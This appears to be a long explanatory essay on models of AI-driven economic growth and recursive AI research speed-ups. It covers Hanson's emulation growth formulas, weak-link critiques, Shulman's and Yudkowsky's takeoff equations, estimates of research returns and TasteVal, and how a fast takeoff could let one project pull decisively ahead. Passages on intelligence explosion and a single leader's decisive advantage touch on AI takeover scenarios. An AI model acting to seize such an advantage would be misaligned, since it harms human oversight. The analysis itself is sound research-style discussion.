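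The growth rate follows from how fast each input grows. In steady growth, ordinary capital keeps pace with output. Computers multiply faster, because each one needs to earn less as its price falls. If output grows at rate g and computer prices fall at rate p, the number of computers grows at g + p. With technology improving at rate t and the human population growing at rate n, the contributions add up to

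g = t + a × n + b × g + c × (g + p)

which rearranges to

g = (t + a × n + c × p) / (1 − b − c)

After the switch, investors can buy labour too, so labour also grows at g + p. The human population then hardly matters, and the formula becomes

g = (t + (a + c) × p) / (1 − a − b − c)

Hanson assumed that technology improves by 1 percent a year, that the population grows by 1.5 percent a year and that computer prices halve every two years. These assumptions give annual growth of 4.3 percent (0.0207 / 0.48) before machine workers and 45 percent (0.1036 / 0.23) afterwards. He also tried a version in which a share of 0.05 stays with human labour because some customers insist on being served by people.

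| | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months |
| A share of 0.05 stays human | 31% | 27 months |

These are instantaneous rates. An economy growing at 45 percent is about 57 percent larger after a full year, because the growth compounds.

Growth rises tenfold for two reasons. Falling computer prices now make labour cheaper as well, which multiplies the numerator by five, and the economy can turn its output into more workers, which halves the denominator. If computers stopped getting cheaper, the formula would give 4.3 percent even with machine workers in every job, no more than before. If prices halved every four years, growth would be about 25 percent, and if they halved every ten years, about 12 percent. Hanson's headline number therefore depends largely on his forecast that progress in computing will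 continue.

The doubling time also depends on how strongly returns diminish. When Hanson raised the exponents by a fifth, and slowed technological growth so that the starting economy still grew at the usual rate, the doubling time with machine workers fell to less than six months.

In reality machines take over jobs a few at a time, and a second version of the model includes this. In this version, people are better than computers at every job, by a factor that varies from job to job. Computers do the jobs where the human advantage is small, and take over more as they get cheaper. In Hanson's example, the human advantage is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by an average of 22 percent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of jobs to three quarters in four years. At the border between human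 and machine jobs, a person earns the machine's cost multiplied by the human advantage. Over those four years the cost falls to a quarter and the advantage triples, so human wages fall by a quarter while output per person more than doubles.

### When technology improves with experience

In the model so far, technology improves at the same rate however large the economy becomes. Hanson also tried a variant in which technology improves with use. General technology rises with the world's cumulative output raised to the power φ, and computer prices fall with cumulative computing raised to the power ψ. Setting φ to 0.23 and ψ to 0.89 reproduces the familiar 16-year doubling time. With that value of ψ, each doubling of cumulative computing cuts computer prices by about 46 percent.

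The growth rate is now

g = a × n / (1 − b − φ − c / (1 − ψ))

When machines take over some labour, a falls and c rises by the same amount. Lowering a from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, but only to 14 years if technology improves at a fixed rate. At 0.24 the fraction's denominator drops below zero, and steady growth is no longer possible. Faster growth then brings more experience, which makes computers cheaper and speeds up growth again, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

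The threshold is very sensitive to ψ. If ψ were 0.85 instead of 0.89, machines would have to take over about twice as much labour before growth became unstable, although that would still be only about 2 percent of output. A more serious doubt is whether experience can keep making computers cheaper at the same rate for another twenty or thirty doublings. Hanson's main estimates assume fixed rates.

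### What competition decides

Competition among investors sets the wage in this model, but growth doesn't depend on it. The growth formula includes the rate at which machine workers get cheaper, but not their cost at any one time. Suppose one company owns the only mind good enough to do the work, and always charges customers twice what a copy costs to provide. With Hanson's exponents, output is about 53 percent lower at any given date than it would be under competition. But it still grows by 45 percent a year, so the economy reaches each level of output only about 20 months later.

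The monopoly has a much larger effect on who gets the money. Customers spend a quarter of all output on labour in either case. Under competition, that quarter pays for computers and interest, whereas a monopoly keeps half of it as profit, so a single company collects an eighth of world output. The monopoly also runs only about a quarter as many copies as a competitive market would.

Competition therefore determines pay per copy, the number of copies, and how the gains are divided. In Hanson's competitive case, the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months. Output doubles every 18 months, so output per worker halves about every two years.

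Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) model has no competition. A single benevolent planner decides how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, research and other capital. Epoch AI chose this design to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how the market for computing works. The model still includes the feedback loop in which output funds investment, investment increases automation, and automation raises output, because this loop requires only that someone is willing to reinvest.

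### Growth modes and the forecast for 2025

Even Hanson's cautious model produced growth far outside modern experience, but he thought history gave some reason to take it seriously. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of exponential growth. In the version he preferred, the hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years, and the industrial economy every 6.3 years. The actual doubling time for industry is about 15 years, and Hanson explained the difference by supposing that the world was still partway through a slow transition.

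To forecast the next mode, he assumed that it would resemble the earlier ones. Each mode had grown over a hundred times faster than the one before, and output had doubled between seven and nine times in each of the two earlier human eras. The results changed a good deal with the version of the method:

| Forecast | When the next mode arrives | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, June 1998 | Within about 50 years | One month to four years |
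| Median quoted in the growth model, 1998 | Around 2025 | One to two years |
| Preferred version, May 2000 | Within the next century | About one to two weeks |
| Magazine article, 2008 | Already overdue, or about 2075 | A week to a month |

The announcement comes from Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a mailing-list message, and the last row comes from his IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. The 2075 date comes from counting the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. Brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, so an industrial era that also lasted 16 doublings would continue for decades more.

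In 2025 and 2026 the world economy has grown by roughly 3 percent a year, a rate that would double it in about 23 years. Doubling in two years would take 41 percent a year. The forecast was a median, which leaves half the probability for later dates, so the miss doesn't refute the whole approach. But Hanson's preferred version also predicted that the industrial mode would become dominant around 2020, with growth rising towards 12 percent a year, and that hasn't happened either. When he tested the method on data up to 1900, the preferred version predicted 22-fold growth in output over the next century. Output actually grew 37-fold, and a simpler version predicted 35-fold.

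His later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, allows more time, predicting that "within a century or so" the economy will switch, over about five years, to doubling every month or faster. One reader complained that most people would be dead before they could check the prediction, and thought the forecast of an 18-month doubling time was much bolder.

By Bain's figures, the cost of AI tokens recently halved in one year, rather than the two years the 1998 model assumed. Hanson's formula with fixed rates implies that growth would rise from 4.3 to about 5.1 percent if machines took over labour worth 1 percent of output. World growth has shown no such rise, so either AI has replaced very little labour so far, or cheap computing adds less to output than the formula assumes.

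*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) replaces the separate modes with one equation, in which a larger economy grows faster. In Roodman's preferred fit, based on output since 10,000 BCE, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. Such a curve reaches infinity on a particular date, and his median estimate is 2047. Since output can't be infinite, he took this as a hint about direction, and thought it might also point to a collapse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to the human population, which reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date passed last month, and the population did not follow the curve.

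Modern data, by contrast, do not show growth accelerating. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an article by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who notes that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change that rate. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount, not a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 percent at first but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200.

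Roodman argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than steady growth. More people have more ideas, everyone can use those ideas, and the extra output can support more people. This loop weakened when families stopped having more children as they got richer. Machine workers would restore it, since a richer economy can always buy more of them. Another acceleration is therefore possible, but two or three earlier transitions are too few to predict when it will come.

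### Tasks that resist automation

Hanson himself wrote an early version of the main objection in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). He argued that a technology which makes one input much cheaper usually adds little to the final product. For example, most of what consumers paid for electricity went to transporting it, so free generation would have had only a minor short-term effect. To speed up the whole economy, a technology would have to raise the return on even the worst project that anybody still funds. Hanson found it hard to see how any single technology could do that, and guessed that the accumulation of many might take about a century and a half.

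Machine labour is the best candidate, because every project uses labour. In his 2008 article, Hanson pointed out that wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, while farming, mining, energy and transport each account for only a few percent. The remaining dispute is about how much of that labour machines can replace and what happens to the rest.

Hanson's production formula is optimistic because it lets an abundant input make up for a scarce one without limit. With infinite machine labour, a single factory would produce infinite output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is 1 in Hanson's formula, but Jones and Tonetti (2026) set it at 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which makes every task a "weak link". For example, a restaurant with unlimited cooks but one waiter can serve only as many tables as the waiter can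 handle.

They asked what would happen if machines did some tasks in unlimited quantities while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| What becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive labour (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
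| Everything except 5% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

With Jones and Tonetti's value, unlimited cognitive labour makes the world only 19 percent richer. The last row shows that the gains depend heavily on σ, and at σ = 1 every number in the table would be infinite. It is hard to measure σ for an economy unlike any in the data.

In the table, the replaced workers also stay idle. The economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated this in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). Clancy described a model of invention in which machines take over half the tasks. The other half still limits progress, but if all the replaced workers can retrain, twice as many people work on the remaining tasks and progress takes half the time. Besiroglu thought that automating three quarters of all tasks could multiply output by ten or even a hundred.

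Jones and Tonetti's formula can be extended to check this. In an economy that uses only labour, making three quarters of the labour unlimited multiplies output by 1.8 when σ is 0.3. If all the replaced workers move to the remaining quarter of the work and do it as well as the people already there, output rises another fourfold, to about seven times its original level. When σ is 0.5, output rises to 16 times its original level. So Besiroglu's lower figure is plausible even if weak links limit output fairly strongly, provided that accountants can become good nurses and electricians and that buildings and equipment don't run short.

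Clancy replied that growth had stayed at about 2 percent even as machines replaced dockworkers, assembly workers and human calculators, who moved to other jobs. He thought explosive growth would require either much faster automation or the automation of everything. Besiroglu expected both, because firms can expand computing by spending more, and because the last bottlenecks become the most profitable to remove. Assuming AI that can do most or all human work, Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance of growth at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more, while Clancy gave 10 to 20 percent.

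### What recent models predict

To turn the historical argument into a forecast, Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast machines had taken over tasks in the American economy since 1950 and how fast the machines had improved. They calculate that 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. The gain came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. They then model automation as speeding up the production of new ideas, which in turn speeds up automation.

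The forecast depends on which past trend continues. If AI follows the pattern of private business as a whole, growth rises only to about 2.5 percent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If the entire economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower case, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never manage the last few percent. Present growth rates are therefore very weak evidence about which of these futures is coming.

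Jones and Tonetti based their historical estimates on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". Their main estimate is that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did, but if ChatGPT reported twice the true rate of automation, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation than Jones will consider. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and AI companies' to weak links. An economist can accept rapid progress in AI and still predict slow growth, and the disagreement will persist until it is clear whether machines will take over the difficult remaining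 tasks.

Short-term estimates also differ widely. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his figures and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his rate.

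Economist Anton Korinek has studied the case in which machines eventually take over all tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the baseline scenario he and Donghyun Suh published in 2024, in which full automation takes 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Hanson's model has the same turning point, which comes when too few tasks are left that machines can't do.

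Growth can also explode before the last weak link is gone if automation advances fast enough, according to a model of linked inventions in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). This weakens the claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks must keep growth ordinary, but it makes the speed of automation even more important.

The tasks that are hardest to automate are most likely to be physical. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical work to Restrepo's model of wages. If computing power has a ceiling, people can keep physical jobs because automating them would cost too much. If computing power grows without limit, people keep these jobs only where no amount of it can automate an essential task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that growth is limited instead by the people who check the machines' work. If machines do 99 percent of a job and the rest is human approval, output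 can grow only as fast as people can approve it. This limit is partly a choice, because a firm could skip the check and outgrow its rivals, at the risk of an expensive mistake.

### Energy, regulation and demand

Output that grows at 45 percent a year, compounded continuously, becomes about 90 times larger in ten years. To get there with today's energy supply, the economy would have to cut the energy used per dollar of output by nearly 99 percent. Otherwise, it would have to build power stations almost as fast as it builds everything else. Hanson's model doesn't separate energy from other capital, and it assumes that new capital is ready immediately and never wears out. In his fast economy, if a factory took a year to build, the economy would be more than 50 percent larger when it opened than when construction began.

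GATE is meant to correct this. In the model, expanding the stock of chips or other capital too quickly raises its cost, and there are limits on energy and an allowance for the heat that large amounts of computing release. Users can also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land. Because they set most of the important assumptions, GATE is more a way of comparing scenarios than a single forecast. It leaves out progress unrelated to AI, and its fixed list of tasks doesn't distinguish manual from mental work, which makes it less useful for judging whether physical jobs will hold growth back.

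Regulation would slow growth far more by limiting the number of machine workers than by making them expensive. A permanent tax that doubled their price would, like the monopoly above, delay the economy by about 20 months, provided that the government and everyone else kept investing as before. If governments instead issued licences that let the total workforce of people and machines grow by only 10 percent a year, then with Hanson's numbers output would grow by about 9 percent a year and take eight years to double. This limit would have to be global, like the limits on copying that Hughes wanted.

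In Hanson's model, people either consume or invest everything the economy makes, so demand does not run short, though some people doubt that anyone would buy so much output. But the model requires very high investment. If investors earn 50 percent a year, about 70 percent of output goes into building more computers, machine workers and other capital, and people consume the rest. Consumption still grows by 45 percent a year, but with most output used for expansion, the economy is a little like Alexander's "Ascended Economy" of companies that sell only to one another. If owners preferred to spend more of their income now, growth would be slower until interest rates rose enough to persuade them to invest more.

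Demand can also limit growth by shifting towards whatever stays scarce. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's comparison of today's desktop computer with the best machines of the early 1970s. The desktop has about 100 million times the computing power, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. As computing became almost free, people used much more of it and spent most of their money on other things, such as housing and medical care. The same could happen to machine thought if what people want most is a home in a particular place or another person's attention. GDP would then leave out some of the benefit. Jones suggests AI might give people decades of extra healthy life, which could be worth more to them than any increase in measured output.

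## How fast AI research speeds itself up

In Hanson's growth model, investors can buy more and cheaper workers, but the workers never redesign themselves. AI research is unusual because its product can do the research. If digital researchers halve the hardware each of them needs, the same computers can run twice as many, and the next improvement may come sooner. The speed of a takeoff depends largely on whether this loop speeds up, holds steady or fades out.

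### Shulman's equation

Shulman described the loop during the 2008 debate, in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He imagined a project that had built a working emulation with a few thousand human engineers. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human one costs to hire, the project is short only of computers. Its stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving the software. It has h units of hardware, and each unit supports e(s) emulated researchers when knowledge stands at s. Knowledge therefore grows at the rate

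ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman didn't specify e(s). A simple choice is s to the power k, where k is the number of times efficiency doubles whenever knowledge doubles. Let starting knowledge and the starting rate both be 1, so that a year of work at the initial pace would equal all the research done before. If k is 1, knowledge grows exponentially. For any other k, the solution is

s = (1 + (1 − k) × h × t)^(1 / (1 − k))

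where t is the time in years.

| k | First doubling of knowledge | Second | Third | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 1.66 years | Doublings keep getting slower |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | Steady doubling |
| 1.5 | 0.59 years | 0.41 years | 0.29 years | Infinite knowledge at two years |

The first doubling takes only about three months longer in the slowest case than in the fastest, so an observer could infer little from early progress about which case was under way.

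In Shulman's equation, ten times as much hardware divides every time in the table by ten but doesn't change whether growth slows down, stays steady or speeds up. In the steady case, each doubling takes 25 days. With k at 0.5, growth still slows down, with the first two doublings taking 30 and 43 days, and with k at 1.5, knowledge becomes infinite after 73 days. The same holds for any function e(s), because hardware, h, only multiplies the rate. The equation therefore doesn't support Shulman's claims that steady doubling needs a different e(s) for each amount of hardware and that ten times as much hardware would bring "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". A project would need a different function only if it had to keep the same doubling time.

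To an outside observer, the faster case could still look like an explosion. If k is 0.5, a year of research multiplies knowledge by 2.25 on the original hardware and by 36 on ten times as much hardware.

The amount of hardware can also affect whether growth speeds up or slows if people still do part of the research. Suppose k is 1.5, human staff do 4 units of research a year and emulations do 1. When knowledge doubles, the total rises from 5 to 6.8, which is less than double, so growth slows at first. With ten times the hardware, the total rises from 14 to 32, which is more than double, so growth speeds up. Shulman may have had something like this in mind when he wrote that diminishing returns could use up the gains from better software while the hardware base was small.

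His equation assumes that ten times as many researchers get ten times as much done. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes models that allow for duplicated work by raising the number of researchers to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, ten times the hardware makes research only 3.2 times as fast, but the pattern again stays the same.

### Yudkowsky's faster researchers

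In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the same debate, Yudkowsky considered researchers who become faster, rather than more numerous like Shulman's. He first assumed that computer speed doubles every 18 months while engineers think at human speed. He then supposed that each doubling takes 18 months of research as the engineers experience it, and imagined running the engineers, and the economy around them, on the chips they produce.

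Let y be the research time that the machines experience and t be calendar time. In suitable units, computer speed is exp(y), the exponential function of y. Since that speed is also the rate at which the researchers experience time,

dy/dt = exp(y), so y = −ln(C − t)

where C is the date at which y becomes infinite. If the researchers move to faster chips once per generation, the first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the second nine and the third four and a half. The whole infinite series takes three years. As Ord notes, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a similar calculation in 1985.

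Yudkowsky didn't expect infinite speed, because chips have physical limits and progress can stall. But a stall would be short in calendar time. If researchers running at 64 times human speed experienced ten years without better chips, about eight weeks would pass on the calendar.

He proposed testing the strength of a feedback loop by asking how much faster researchers would work if they had a much better version of their own product. With chips from six doublings ahead, his uploaded researchers would run 64 times as fast. If Intel's human engineers had received computers from ten years ahead, he guessed that the next doubling might have taken 17 months instead of 18. Readers objected that chip designers need powerful computers to simulate their designs, so the effect at Intel may have been larger than he thought.

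Yudkowsky called this scenario unrealistic and not even very interesting, because nobody in it gets any smarter. He also objected, as he had to counting agents, that more minds, faster minds, larger minds and better-designed minds bring different returns. One mind running a thousand times faster can speed up a series of steps that must be done in order, which a thousand copies can't, but neither will help if the next step needs an insight that a mind of that design can't reach.

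### Hanson's reply

Hanson commented that Yudkowsky's model was "extremely stark" and left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models. In "Wrapping Up", he objected more generally that dozens of relevant factors usually grow together and many speed one another up, yet the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two factors that help each other and leaves out diminishing returns can build a model in which growth runs to infinity. For a real foom, he argued, the feedback loop would have to be much stronger than everything that dampens it.

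A feedback loop doesn't have to make growth rates rise. If chips improve at a rate proportional to the quality of design tools, and tools improve at a rate proportional to the quality of chips, both settle into exponential growth at a constant rate.

Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used either. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky argued that the tools sped up the team's engineering too little for each improvement to keep leading to more. The example is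 weak evidence about tools that can think, because Engelbart's engineers still had to do the thinking themselves.

Hanson also asked how many powerful insights AI research had left to find. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would together improve it a millionfold, which he thought was nowhere near enough for the takeover Yudkowsky feared.

### Gain per round and time per round

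In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the dispute as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more an AI improves when it applies its improved abilities to AI research. He compared three positions to a nuclear pile in which each neutron leads, on average, to fewer than one new neutron, slightly more than one, or far more than one.

In the "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more computing, and self-improvement dies out. In the "combustion", which he attributed roughly to Hanson, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. The "explosion" was his own view. He argued that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take evolution ten times as long as the step before it. He also argued that people had achieved all their compound growth without being able to use it to enlarge or speed up their brains, whereas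 an AI could reinvest its gains in improving itself.

How fast AI research speeds itself up depends on how quickly an engineer at a given level of ability can find the next improvement. The evolutionary argument shows that natural selection could produce better brains without foresight, but we can't infer that rate from it.

Yudkowsky's reactor example also shows why the length of a round matters. In the first man-made reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and output doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because it depended on the small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had reached the same multiplication factor on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

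Ord points out that Shulman's equation assumes an improvement helps as soon as somebody discovers it, but developers must train a model before it can help with the next one, and a training run can take three months or more. With k at 1.5, the tenth doubling in Shulman's model would take nine days and the twentieth seven hours. Ord proves that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless each round of improvement gets shorter, approaching zero fast enough. If rounds have a minimum length, growth can still be faster than exponential when the gains per round increase, but it can't become infinite.

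Ord thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate as machines replaced people, settle at a fast exponential rate once rounds of research could get no shorter, and eventually level off. This resembles Hanson's jump to a faster growth mode, but Ord doesn't find it reassuring. A constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

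Researchers now usually call Shulman's k the returns to research effort, or r, and try to estimate it from past progress in software. The estimates matter most for a laboratory where AI does all the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

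In Shulman's equation, efficiency must improve by a factor of 10^(k / (k − 1)) for its percentage growth rate to rise tenfold. That factor is about 130 when k is 1.9 and a million when k is 1.2, so at the low estimate the growth rate rises tenfold only if software can still improve a millionfold without its returns falling.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study today's laboratories, where people still do part of the work. They ask when progress would be self-sustaining, meaning it would keep accelerating without additional people or chips. For that to happen, two effects combined must make discoveries come more than 1 percent faster for each 1 percent improvement in software. The first is that past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder. The second is that better software makes AI more capable, which speeds up the search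 for better software. They cite earlier studies, including a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought, which found that the first effect isn't enough alone.

To apply the condition, they use Epoch AI's index of general AI capability. They estimate that for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by only around 9 percent, though the loop seems to be getting stronger. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls this calibration "very loose". The most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

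The 9 percent figure is consistent with an r above 1, because an r of 1.5 means the loop would accelerate if AI did all the research, and the 9 percent reflects the research people still do.

That share is shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from staff writing their own code to agents writing entire files. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits to over 80 percent between January 2025 and May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article, reports that code output per person had grown eightfold.

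Writing code eight times as fast makes AI research less than eight times as fast, because researchers also have to choose problems, wait for experiments and work out what the results mean. If coding takes up 40 percent of a project's time and the other work doesn't speed up, the project still takes 65 percent as long as before.

### Measuring research taste

"Research taste" is skill at choosing problems and experiments. Until recently, forecasters had to guess how good AI was at it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the part that concerns experiments. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, which was the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100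 chip.

They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and gave them the same coding agent and budget. They compared models with the best human attempt at each task. If the expert who made that attempt needed all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It needed about 17 hours to match what the best expert did in 40 hours. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

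Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast by the AI Futures Project. With the parameters that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, improving taste alone made each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last in 51 percent of simulations. Using the measured trend raised that share to 88 percent and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

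They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that the untested parts of taste improve just as fast. When they added taste to Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop became self-sustaining for most plausible values, provided that AI ran the whole laboratory. It wasn't self-sustaining for any of those values if a third of research spending still went to people and experiments took more than about 30 percent.

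Choosing which problems deserve study may be harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and scored the models by how often they agreed with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. The test covers only 92 pairs and does not measure which proposal would have worked.

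TasteVal's tasks also came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but researchers at a leading laboratory often work without such a score.

### Scarce computing or scarce ideas

An automated laboratory could easily have more researchers than it can supply with experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of them or more. Suppose a laboratory sets aside 100,000 chips for experiments. A thousand human researchers would have 100 chips each, but a million AI researchers would have a tenth of a chip each. An experiment that needs 40 hours on one chip would take each AI researcher 400 hours.

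How much this slows progress depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers' labour and computing. In their baseline model, the two replace each other easily, so research could accelerate on fixed hardware. When they allowed for experiments that grow with the largest models, the elasticity fell to about zero, meaning extra researchers would be nearly useless without extra chips. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments to larger models, but nobody has published enough data to show how well this works at the largest scale.

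Jaffe and Sherburn provide some evidence that more reasoning can reduce the computing needed for experiments. Opus 5.0 got more out of the same experimental budget when it reasoned for longer. A version that had to keep thinking between experiments wrote down predictions and rules for stopping failed runs, and was 1.38 times as efficient as the normal version, though the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. Models are also getting better at predicting results, and a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. But all these experiments used a single chip, so they can't rule out Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic case, which concerns experiments at the largest scale.

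TasteVal gives more reason to worry about ideas. Scores after the full 40 hours, measured against the experts' results, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Models are getting through the easy gains much sooner without getting much further. At the fitted rates, a year of progress makes them 16 times as efficient at reaching a given score but multiplies their final scores by only 1.8.

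Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model check 540 of the final submissions for novelty. Most combined or tuned known methods, some changed a known component, and none introduced a new component. A check of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs found nothing new either. But the human experts also invented nothing on these tasks, so such short projects may reward skilful use of known methods.

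*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software progress that makes AI researchers cheaper to run from progress that lets them do more kinds of research. If AI researchers only get cheaper, the tasks that people still have to do continue to hold back research. If doubling the level of technology also cuts the human share of tasks from 20 to 14 percent, this bottleneck shrinks as AI research advances. The model leaves out shortages of computing for experiments, so it can't show whether human tasks or computing would limit research first.

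Computing power and training time are likely to be the first limits on how fast AI research speeds itself up, because a laboratory can copy AI researchers much faster than it can add chips or finish a training run. Better judgment about which experiments to run eases these limits, because researchers learn more from each one. If they then exhaust the known methods, further acceleration will depend on whether AI can find new ones.

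## Whether one project pulls ahead of all others

A tenfold speed-up in AI research could reach every leading laboratory at about the same time, or it could stay inside one of them. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's public debate of 2011, an audience member asked whether a quicker climb from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability would make it more likely that one project pulled ahead of the rest. Both agreed that it would if everything else kept its old pace. Hanson added that the climb's speed has to be compared with the economy's, because a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month.

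If ability doubles at a regular pace, a simple formula turns a lead in time into a lead in ability:

lead in ability = 2^(lead in time / doubling time)

A project one year ahead of its rivals is 1.4 times as capable as they are if capability doubles every two years, 4 times if it doubles every six months, and 4,096 times if it doubles every month. A one-year lead that hardly matters today could therefore be decisive in a fast takeoff, but only if rivals still needed a year to catch up. If copying speeds up as much as inventing does, the leader's advantage in capability stays the same however fast capability doubles.

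### Hanson's race between emulation projects

Hanson expected rivals to catch up. His post "Emulations Go Foom" (22 November 2008), which he and Yudkowsky reprint with its comments, describes a race to build the first emulation.

Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and their failures would show others what to avoid. Exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so even a trillion-dollar project with a 1 percent chance of success might be good value for society. But Hanson doubted that anyone who controlled a trillion dollars would believe the case for it, since too many clever people make wild claims.

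Eventually one project would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. After that news, investors would put enormous sums into its rivals. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought the rivals could follow much the same route. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would use that time to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson expected costs to fall by several orders of magnitude, with the easy savings coming first and most of the rest coming from many small improvements.

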